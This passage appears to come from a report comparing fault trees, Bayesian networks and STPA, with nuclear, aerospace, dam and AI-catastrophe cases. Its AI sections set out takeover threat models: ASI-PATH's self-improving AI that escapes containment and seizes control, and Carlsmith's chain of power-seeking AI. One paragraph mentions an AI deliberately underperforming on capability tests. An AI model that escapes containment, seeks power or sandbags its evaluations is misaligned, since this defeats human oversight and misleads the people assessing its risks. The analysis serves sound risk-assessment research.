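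An analyst who includes the power cut in the tree can still get the wrong answer by calculating gate by gate. With "no power" under each motor separately, each motor branch has a probability of about 0.31, and multiplying the two gives about 0.10. The correct figure is 0.30, because a single power cut stops both motors. The flood and the power cut together form a cut set, so neither motor has to break.

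Analysts who expect many such links can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. Jackson and colleagues recommend it because it shows dependencies explicitly and lets analysts update estimates as evidence arrives. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for them. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

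### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known test of these methods is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known by its report number, WASH-1400. A 1957 government study had estimated the damage from a reactor accident but could not estimate how likely one was. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who thought the chance was around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but it conceded that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

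Fault trees offered a way to calculate the chance of an accident that had never happened. Some officials also hoped the result would prove reactors safe, according to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* (2011). (PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is the general name for this kind of work.) Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the Reactor Safety Study, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission ran it from day to day. The study began in the summer of 1972 and took three years.

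Rasmussen's team examined one reactor of each of the two types in commercial use in the United States. It looked for ways the fuel could overheat and melt, either because the reactor lost its cooling water or because something forced a shutdown and the shutdown or the cooling afterwards failed. Where reactor records had too little data to calculate failure rates, the team used records of similar equipment in other industries. To estimate the harm, it used 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

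NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the team expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team thought most core melts would kill nobody. It estimated a one in a million chance each year that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many in a US city. The executive summary put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

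### What the reviewers found

Critics attacked these numbers almost immediately. In 1977, the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the NRC's position in its own review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. That same year, after a congressman complained about the executive summary, the NRC appointed a seven-member panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel included both earlier critics and defenders of the study.

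Lewis and colleagues thought fault trees and event trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain the factor of five was too small. The team had studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others. Many of those 98 lacked an automatic pump shutoff. In one of the two reactors the team had studied, this shutoff cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten.

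The panel was harshest about the treatment of common-cause failures. One example was the calculation for three neighbouring control rods, which slide into the reactor to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails to insert about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail about once in a trillion times. If all three fail in 1 percent of the cases in which one does, the figure is one in a million. Rasmussen's team had no good way to choose between these assumptions, so it multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind" and pointed out that an ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million.

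The effect on the final result was probably smaller than this example suggests. During a test, operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the whole rapid-shutdown system out of action. NRC staff used that event to estimate how often such systems would fail when needed. Their estimate was four to five times the study's, which is a serious error but far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

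In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that a single cause could disable several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only remaining source of water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. The study did not treat fire as an important way for an accident to start.

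Rasmussen's team did analyse the Browns Ferry fire in an appendix, but not very well. Four of the valves had lasted five and a half hours, and the team treated their failure as random, calculating a 63 percent chance that they could have failed sooner. The valves failed because they ran on compressed air from a common tank, which frequent use had emptied. The panel remarked that, by the team's reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

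Some errors in the study made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team gave no credit for improvisation by operators, which had helped at Browns Ferry, and often used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation. Lewis and colleagues also defended the study's use of expert judgement where data were missing, as long as the authors labelled it clearly. They compared such judgement to betting odds at a racetrack, which match the results closely over time. They were more worried about events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

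In January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings in its *Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report*. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method.

### Three Mile Island and the record since

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open after an unplanned shutdown, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

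The Three Mile Island accident cast some doubt on the study's main estimate, a core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The United States had only several hundred reactor-years of experience, so a core melt by then was quite unlikely at that rate. The accident fitted the study's ranking of causes much better. Rasmussen's team had concluded that unplanned shutdowns, small leaks of cooling water and human errors contributed a large part of the risk, and the accident involved all three. Months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for not giving these causes enough weight in its research and rules. According to NASA's handbook, the nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment after the accident. NASA had stopped making such calculations when one produced an unacceptably low chance of mission success, and resumed them only after the loss of the space shuttle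 Challenger in 1986.

The study's numbers still had defenders. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, argued that the results were more likely too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, a 1981 article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the core-melt figure with operating experience and concluded that it could not be an underestimate. One of the article's three data sets combined US Navy reactors with the world's commercial ones. Lewis and colleagues had already questioned the relevance of naval experience, which amounted to about 2,000 reactor-years, against some 300 for the largest commercial reactors.

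The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The five best-known core melts happened at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Five in 20,000 is 1 in 4,000, which is five times the study's estimate and at the edge of its stated uncertainty. Later assessments of individual plants have typically given lower figures, often between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. On a simple count, core melts have been more common than the calculations imply.

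People who defend the calculations have reasonable objections to this count. Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from the reactors in the study. The US record alone shows one core melt in 4,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. That is compatible with a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one accident by now. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so a historical average includes many reactors as they were before those changes. Critics can respond that including partial melts at early and experimental reactors would raise the count, and that improvements after an accident mostly address the causes it revealed.

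The largest disagreement in the arithmetic is over how to count Fukushima. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the probability of five or more core melts in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 0.4 percent, which is strong evidence against the rate. Counting Fukushima as one accident reduces the total from five to three, and the probability of three or more would be about 8 percent, which is much weaker evidence. The case for counting it once is that an earthquake cut the outside power to all three reactors and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Treating the three melts as independent would repeat the mistake of multiplying the failure probabilities of the two gate motors. But a count of one leaves out the fact that people living near the plant faced three damaged reactors, a possibility that an estimate made for one reactor at a time does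 not include.

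## Estimating the probability of a global catastrophe from its component causes

The dispute over the reactor record is whether to count three accidents or five, but there has never been a nuclear war between the United States and Russia or a permanent loss of human control over AI. A count of zero gives only an upper limit on the probability. An event with annual probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not happening in n years. For 37 years, this chance is below 5 percent if p is above about 0.08. So 37 years without a war are good evidence against an annual probability above 8 percent, but only weak evidence for choosing between 2 percent and 0.02 percent.

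As with the hypothetical dam, an analyst can still break the event into steps and use records to estimate the probability of those that have happened before, such as false alarms and international crises. But at least one step, usually the last, has almost no record, so someone has to estimate its probability by judgment.

### A war started by mistake

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fault tree for a war in which one country launches its missiles because it wrongly believes another country has attacked. The tree leaves out deliberate first strikes and launches without orders.

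The model follows the US warning procedure, on the assumption that Russia's is similar. When either satellites or radar detect a possible missile, operators check the signal. If the other kind of sensor confirms it, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they are confident enough, they brief the president, who may have half an hour or almost no time to decide.

In calm periods, the tree requires that both kinds of sensor give a false alarm, that officials pass it on to the country's leaders, and that the leaders launch. During a crisis, an alarm from just one kind of sensor can also be enough if operators cannot explain it in time. A nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike can also set off either branch.

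| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from one kind of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | US figures for 1977–1983 |
| Alarms confirmed by the other kind | None or two a year | US figures for 1977–1983 |
| Start of a US–Russian crisis | Most likely 0.02 a year, at most 0.06 | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Leaders launch after a serious false alarm in a calm period | One in three on average | One case, with no launch |
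| Leaders launch after a serious false alarm in a crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

The last two rows come from a formula for estimating the probability of events that have never happened. The analyst first treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on n occasions when the event could have happened and did not. This gives the distribution f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, whose average is 1/(n + 2). In an online appendix, Barrett and colleagues count one such occasion for calm periods. In 1995 Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a submarine-launched missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. With n = 1, the average is one in three. A second harmless scare would have lowered it to one in four. These figures reflect the lack of data rather than evidence about how presidents behave.

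The June 2013 preprint reports results from 10,000 runs of the model, with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The median is 0.009 wars a year and the mean is 0.02. The 90 percent range is 0.0002 to 0.07, or from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14 years.

The estimate depends largely on whether leaders would ever believe a false alarm when relations are calm. In the main version of the model, they might. If they would not, the median falls to 0.003, the mean to 0.01 and the bottom of the range to 0.00001.

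The calm-period branch is simple enough to approximate by hand. US warning systems averaged 0.86 confirmed alarms a year, so two countries with the same rate would have about 1.7 a year, or 63 in 37 years. If none of those had reached the leaders, the formula would give the next one a 1 in 65 chance of doing so. That makes 0.026 serious scares a year, and a one in three chance of launch reduces this to 0.009 wars a year. With half as many alarms, the chance that the next one reaches the leaders would rise to about 1 in 34, because officials would have had fewer opportunities to show that they catch mistakes, and the result would still be more than 0.008 wars a year. In this simplified version, the number of alarms, which is the only input with plenty of data, barely affects the result. It matters more in the full model, but Barrett and colleagues found that reducing false alarms there also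 reduced the estimated risk less than proportionally.

The authors advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific results. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time, the median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. If both lowered their alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.005, but that follows almost directly from assuming that a country on lowered alert would not launch. An error in the estimate of how readily leaders launch would change the figures for both policies by about the same proportion, so the ranking could be right even if the totals are wrong.

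There are few outside checks on the model's estimate. Martin Hellman had earlier estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 percent a year, close to the model's median. But the model took its crisis probabilities from Hellman, so the two estimates are not fully independent. His also covers more kinds of war. A later RAND report, which also used simple fault trees, noted that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

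### The branches of ASI-PATH

There are no decades of false alarms to count when estimating the probability of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree for such a catastrophe but assigns no probabilities. The model, ASI-PATH, covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent, takes control of the world and causes a catastrophe.

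Six conditions must all hold:

- The AI gains control of the world (AND)
  - Repeated self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
  - Somebody builds a seed AI.
  - Containment fails.
- The AI uses that control to cause a catastrophe (AND)
  - Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
  - It does not develop safe goals by itself.
  - Nothing deters it.

Below this level there are many alternatives. The seed AI could be a new design or a digital copy of a human brain. A new design could have broad human-level ability, or it could be weak at most tasks but very good at AI research. A copy would require three successive steps to succeed: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital description and running that description as a simulation. The AI's goals could be unsafe because nobody tried to make them safe, because the theory was wrong, because of a coding error or because an adversary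 interfered.

Barrett and Baum did not always know whether to join branches with an AND gate or an OR gate. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI changes itself. If any one of these measures is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one of them fails, which calls for an OR gate. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure has an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that safety fails is 6 percent with the AND gate and 94 percent with the OR gate. Better estimates for the four measures would do little to close that gap. Their explanation of the containment branch has a similar problem, because it links limits on self-improvement and containment of the finished superintelligence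 first with "or" and then with "and".

The model was meant to help people choose between ways of reducing the risk. Barrett and Baum attached five such measures to the tree: review boards for risky projects, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Review boards, for example, could stop a project before it builds a seed AI, or require it to have some form of containment. Without probabilities, the tree shows where each measure would act but not which would help most.

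The probability also depends on which outcome the analyst counts as the loss. For their paper, Barrett and Baum assumed that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe, though they noted that this is contestable. An analyst who counts permanent loss of control as the loss would remove the three conditions about how the AI uses its power, which can raise the probability of the loss but not lower it.

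### Carlsmith's six steps

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used a chain of this kind, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes and carries out plans and understands how to gain power | 0.65 |
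| They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 0.40 |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith said his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, so the original figure is now useful mainly as an example of the method.

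### How a long chain can mislead

Critics of such estimates sometimes cite the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone can make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a moderate probability.

Part of the problem is that the steps depend on common factors. Fault trees for machines have this problem too, but a long chain makes it worse. For example, suppose six steps all depend on whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control, and the two cases are equally likely. Every step has a probability of 0.9 if control is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. Each step considered alone has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 percent. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, or about 27 percent.

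A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's third step requires safe systems to be *much* harder to build than unsafe ones, but a careless company could deploy an unsafe system even if a safe one were only slightly harder to build. People could also use an obedient AI to seize power. His chain leaves this out because it covers only power that nobody meant the AI to have.

Hedging can distort the estimate in either direction. Someone who thinks each of six steps is 95 percent likely, but writes 80 percent to be safe, lowers the product from 74 percent to 26 percent. Cautious estimates of the individual steps then produce a rather bold claim about the whole. Conversely, someone who thinks a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but feels silly writing that down, may write 1 in 10, which makes the product a hundred times too high.

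Splitting an event into more steps can lower its estimated probability even when the analyst has no data on any of them. In the nuclear model, Barrett and colleagues had no data on whether a nuclear terrorist attack would take place in the United States or Russia, whether it would look like a missile attack, or whether officials would then alert their leaders. They let each probability fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each averages one half and the three together average one in eight. If they had treated all three as a single step in the same way, the average would have been one half. They called the choice somewhat arbitrary but thought a low result reasonable. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, warn that this way of representing ignorance is sensitive to how the analyst structures the model.

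### Changing two of the steps

Defenders of these estimates can reply that the faults come from careless use. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the product is exact even when the steps are strongly dependent. In the hard-or-easy example, each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control. The correct conditional probabilities are therefore 0.50, 0.82, 0.89 and then about 0.90 for each remaining step, which multiply to the correct 27 percent. Analysts can add other routes to the model as branches under an OR gate. Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities, so it would be unfair to say he simply assumed independence.

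This reply is right about the arithmetic, but the conditional probabilities are still hard to estimate. To answer Carlsmith's fifth question, a forecaster has to imagine that AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, and then work out what that implies about everyone's ability to stop them. A forecaster who doesn't fully account for that damage will probably give too low a number.

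The two steps that Carlsmith put at 0.40 are good ones to vary, because both depend heavily on how hard AI is to control:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original figures | 5% |
| Third and fifth steps both at 0.20 | 1.3% |
| Third and fifth steps both at 0.60 | 12% |
| The same, plus an independent route with a 5% probability | 16% |

Every version uses conditional probabilities correctly, and none of the changed figures is outlandish. Raising the two steps to 0.60 produces a figure like Carlsmith's later one, although many other changes would do the same. The product is better read as a summary of one person's judgement than as a measurement. Unlike a bare "5 percent", it lets a reader who disagrees point to the step responsible. Barrett and Baum similarly argue that averaging the answers of a group of experts can hide disagreement about fundamental assumptions, so it is sometimes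 better to leave the answers separate.

### SaferAI's method

The hard-or-easy example is already a small Bayesian network, in which arrows run from one "parent" (how hard AI is to control) to six steps. If the first step happens, the probability of "hard" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the later steps more likely.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, uses such networks to combine its estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six stages, which they have tested in depth only on cyberattacks. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who worked on the nuclear model and ASI-PATH.)

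1. The team chooses scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, from which it selected a small, representative set.
2. It divides each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage and the damage done.
3. It estimates these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, largely from past incidents.
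4. It selects evidence about what AI models can do, mainly scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. It asks experts how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. It combines the answers by simulation to get a range for the total annual harm.

The fifth stage takes the most work. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them, which can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. The team has therefore tried using language models as experts. In one comparison, the models' answers closely followed those of one of two human groups. To test whether human reviewers pay attention, the team sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had altered along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one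 reviewer, in the field with the most data.

The method partly protects against the problems of long chains. Each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. The team also stops dividing a stage when it has data on how often the whole stage succeeds but not on how it succeeds. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert asked a broad question can allow for routes that nobody has listed. Experts asked about fragments may each imagine a different attack, in which case their combined answers don't describe any of those attacks.

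Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks other protections. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term, the probability that something happens by a route not in the model, but they set it to zero for simplicity. If two independent routes have success rates of 20 and 10 percent, the chance that at least one works is 28 percent. A 10 percent leak would raise that to 35 percent.

The model also leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although more people will presumably try an attack that is more likely to work. Suppose AI helps attackers either a little, with 10 attempts a year and 10 percent succeeding, or a lot, with 100 attempts a year and 50 percent succeeding. If the two cases are equally likely, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 16.5 successful attacks a year. The correct average is 25.5,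 because the two cases produce 1 and 50 successful attacks a year.

Weak testing could cause a larger error. If testers fail to bring out what an AI can do, or if the AI deliberately does badly on the tests, every risk estimate that relies on those scores will be too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model included the probability of this happening, that probability would matter more than any other input.

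They believe the approach would also work for biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but do not claim it works for slow, diffuse harms such as disruption to the labour market. Loss of control, however, has no "without AI" baseline, which the third stage needs.

### Bands, networks and thresholds

*Adapting probabilistic risk assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead of from selected scenarios. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do and the parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from incompetence as well as from competence, and they trace pathways both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. The likelihood of a harmful scenario comes from a short chain:

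P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Assessors then place the result in a broad band. Murray and colleagues say that the bands are coarse and together span several orders of magnitude. A broad band suits the evidence better than a figure such as 5.1 percent, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two similar safeguards. Murray and colleagues also think the search through the system is systematic but could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so the endorsement is not independent.

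Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper, which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, compares two other proposals. One builds scenarios and estimates the risk of each. The other uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a developer may not exceed. The paper treats their strengths as complementary and discusses when each is more appropriate. The two approaches can overlap. SaferAI's method, for example, starts from scenarios and combines them in a Bayesian network. Whoever builds such a network has to choose its events and arrows, and scenarios are a natural source for both.

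A threshold is easier to enforce when there is a long record to compare it with. According to Murray and colleagues, US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator who set a limit of 1 percent a year for inadvertent nuclear war could not tell from the 2013 model whether the risk was below it, because the model's range extends well above and below that figure. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They think the AI industry should do the same, but say that developers do not yet understand the inner workings of their models well enough to offer strong guarantees.

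### A precise answer from imprecise inputs

A preprint from June 2026 applies a bow-tie diagram to the loss of human control over AI. It estimates the probability of this by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range from 11.3 to 14.4 percent. Both the estimate and the range warrant caution.

The preprint's inputs are opinions drawn from papers, books and surveys of experts. They are a starting probability for each of six threats, typically between 5 and 30 percent, and the chance that each safeguard fails, typically between 30 and 80 percent for safeguards meant to prevent the loss. Several of the safeguards, such as international rules on advanced AI, have no record of success or failure against an advanced AI system. A calculation that starts from expert opinion is likely to produce a result close to that opinion, yet the preprint presents its agreement with expert surveys as support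 for the result.

The range is narrow because the simulation draws each input separately, so high values for some threats tend to cancel out low values for others. But if experts are too optimistic about one threat, they are probably too optimistic about the rest. When a sensitivity test moved all six threats up or down together, the result ran from 8.2 to 17.9 percent, far outside the stated range. The simulation also treats the safeguards as independent, although the same alignment techniques protect against three of the six threats.

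The top of the nuclear model's 90 percent range was 350 times the bottom, even though the model used seven years of false-alarm counts. The preprint has no comparable record, but the top of its range is less than 1.3 times the bottom.

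## Finding unsafe control and missing feedback with STPA

Analysts use STPA to find ways a system could reach a loss, but it doesn't produce probabilities. A loss can occur even when every part does what its designers specified, in which case there is no failure rate to look up.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it came in to land. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024), John Thomas, an MIT engineer who developed STPA with Leveson, describes a descent in which every part worked as designed. The lander's legs unfolded on the way down, which shook the footpads and caused their sensors to send the computer a brief signal. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour. It sent no data during the descent, so investigators could only call this the most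 probable explanation.

According to Thomas, the safety assessment had relied on methods that look for failures, such as fault trees. In a typical entry he imagines, the software acts only if all three touchdown sensors agree, so all three would have to fail together, and the chance of that is one in a billion. Even if that figure were correct, it would not account for unfolding legs, which can set off three healthy sensors at once. The software lacked a rule that the engines must stay on unless the sensors were indicating a landing at that moment.

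Aircraft have had similar accidents. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose software kept the thrust reversers, which help a plane stop, locked until it detected certain signs of landing. One sign was a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut. In one landing, the software did not release the reversers until nine seconds after touchdown. The pilots could not override it, and the plane overran the runway and caught fire. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) recounts an exercise in which a fighter pilot selected a dummy missile but fired a live one at another aircraft. An antenna was in front of the dummy's tube, and the plane's selection system substituted another missile whenever something blocked the chosen tube.

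An analyst who asks how each part could break is unlikely to find a bad requirement, even though writing one can fairly be called a failure too.

### Controllers and what they believe

In STAMP, Leveson's accident model, a controller is a person, program or organisation that gives commands, and the controlled process is whatever those commands are meant to change. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the state of the process. The controller uses it to update its process model, which is its representation of the system's state. In a program, this may be just a stored number.

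Theo Klein, who works on the reliability of Google Maps, describes a wrong process model in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. His colleagues had designed a program to add road closures to the map by comparing each new list of closures with the previous one and adding whatever was new. If an attempt to add a closure failed, the next comparison would show no difference, and the program would never try again. Google Maps might then send drivers into a parade that the company had known about for months. In effect, the program's process model was that the map always matched the previous list, and the program received no feedback from the map that could correct that assumption.

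Controllers can also control other controllers. A manager may control an operator, who controls a set of gates. STPA analysts draw all these loops in one diagram, called the control structure.

### The four steps at the dam

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps. The hypothetical dam with two gates can illustrate them. In this version, the operator needs a duty manager's approval before opening the gates, because the released water can flood the land downstream.

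**Step 1 is to define the losses, hazards and constraints.** The loss is that water from the reservoir kills people. One hazard is water above the crest, and another is a release through the gates while people are in the river channel below. Each constraint is the reverse of a hazard: the water must stay below the crest, and the gates must not release water onto people. "Hazard states give you time," according to slides from a workshop that Google engineers gave at a 2025 conference of the computing association USENIX. A system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before anyone is harmed.

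**Step 2: the control structure.** For the dam, the diagram would contain these links:

- The forecast office sends the operator estimates of the inflow.
- A gauge sends the operator the current lake level.
- The operator asks the duty manager for approval, and the manager gives or refuses it.
- The operator commands the motors, which move the gates and so change the lake level.

This already shows two gaps. The manager learns about the lake only from the operator's request, and neither of them gets any information about whether people are in the channel. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a similar case, a real diagram of only four boxes in which the analysts immediately noticed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. He says most software developers design the commands thoughtfully but spend much less time, if any, on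 the feedback.

In step 3, the analyst identifies **unsafe control actions** by asking when each command would lead to a hazard. These actions fall into four types. Each entry has to include the context, because "open the gates" is neither safe nor unsafe by itself.

| Type | When "open the gates" is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not order the gates open although the lake is on course to reach the crest |
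| Given when it causes a hazard | The operator orders the gates open while people are in the channel below |
| Wrong time or order | The operator gives the order too late for the gates to open before the water reaches the crest, or gives it before sounding the warning sirens |
| Wrong duration | The operator stops raising the gates too soon, while the lake is still rising, or keeps raising them until the release floods a campsite |

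**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons a controller might give each unsafe command, and reasons a good command might have no effect. In one scenario, the order at the dam comes late even though the equipment works and the staff are careful.

### A command half an hour late

Suppose the rain becomes much heavier at midnight and the lake will reach the crest at 6:00. The forecast office takes three hours to update its forecast, which reaches the operator at 3:00. He asks for approval at once. The manager spends two hours checking who is downstream and agrees at 5:00. The gates take an hour and a half to open, so they are open at 6:30, half an hour after water starts running over the dam.

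3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5 hours, against the 6 available

The operator had to give the order by 4:30 to have the gates open by 6:00. At 4:30, the lake was still below the crest and the manager was still checking. Everyone worked at the usual speed, and each delay would have been acceptable if the others had been shorter.

The requirement that follows is about the sum of the delays:

forecast time + approval time + opening time ≤ time to reach the crest − safety margin

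The calculation should use the shortest time in which any storm the dam has to survive could raise the lake to the crest. If that time is six hours and the margin is one hour, the delays may total five hours, so the owner has to cut an hour and a half from them. Faster motors alone could not do that, because the gates would have to open instantly. Issuing forecasts within an hour would save two hours. Letting the operator open the gates without approval once the lake passes a set level would also save two hours, but he would then need another way to check for people downstream. Somebody also has to be responsible for the total delay, because the forecast office, the manager and the maintenance crew each control only part of it.

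In this scenario the motors work and the operator gives the command, so the earlier fault tree would count the dam as safe. If one extreme flood in ten rises this quickly, the delay alone causes 0.001 overtoppings a year, about 70 times the tree's original estimate of 1.4 in 100,000. Better motors or a backup generator would not reduce this risk.

An analyst could easily add "the gates open too late" to the tree as another branch under the OR gate, and a careful one might have written "the spillway does not open in time" from the start. Fault trees can therefore represent this cause, but their procedure doesn't prompt the analyst to look for it, whereas STPA has the analyst consider the timing of every command. Once the analyst knows about the delay, the fault tree is better for working out how much it matters.

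The two methods also differ on the float switch that would open the gates automatically. It would remove the delays for forecasting and approval, provided it acts at least an hour and a half before the water reaches the crest. But it would also open the gates even if people were in the channel. The fault tree cannot show that problem because its only top event is overtopping, so opening the gates always counts as an improvement.

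### Making the last step less improvised

For unsafe control actions, STPA gives analysts four types and a fixed form of sentence. For loss scenarios, it used to give them mainly a diagram of a control loop with possible flaws marked on it. Thomas quotes a complaint that this step "feels ad-hoc" compared with the one before, and beginners could get stuck on it. His newer procedure sorts scenarios by where the loop goes wrong. Applied to the late order at the dam, it gives four starting points:

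| Where the loop goes wrong | What happens | Example at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision | The information is correct and on time, but the controller acts late | The operator has the forecast but waits for approval |
| The feedback | The danger is real, but the information does not show it in time | The forecast is three hours behind the storm |
| The path of the command | The controller acts in time, but the command arrives late | The order waits in a queue behind a routine equipment test |
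| The controlled process | The command arrives in time, but the process responds late | The gates need an hour and a half to open |

Each of the four types of unsafe control action has its own version of these rows, which makes 16 combinations for every command. For each combination, the analyst looks for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) advises analysts to start with broad scenarios, look for solutions, and add detail where they have not found a solution.

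The Mars lander shows how this can lead to a cause that nobody had in mind. In the feedback row, one possible scenario is that the sensors indicate a landing while the lander is in the air. If the sensors are working, they must be detecting vibration. The analyst, who doesn't need to know much about landers to get this far, can then ask the spacecraft's engineers what could shake the footpads before landing. Thomas lists the unfolding of the legs and the opening of the parachute. These answers suggest remedies, such as ignoring very short signals or checking them against the radar altimeter.

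The dam example also shows a weakness of STPA. The half-hour delay comes from three of the four rows, and a team that reviews the rows separately could accept each delay as reasonable, so someone still has to add them up.

Thomas lists trials of the procedure since 2016 in aviation, nuclear power, cars and software, and says that each one uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. These included catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. The results are encouraging, but Thomas is summarising trials of his own method, and a second analysis with any method may find things that the first one missed. Comparative trials, in which teams analyse the same system with different methods, are better evidence. He acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to teach, and says it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

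### What Google spent and what it found

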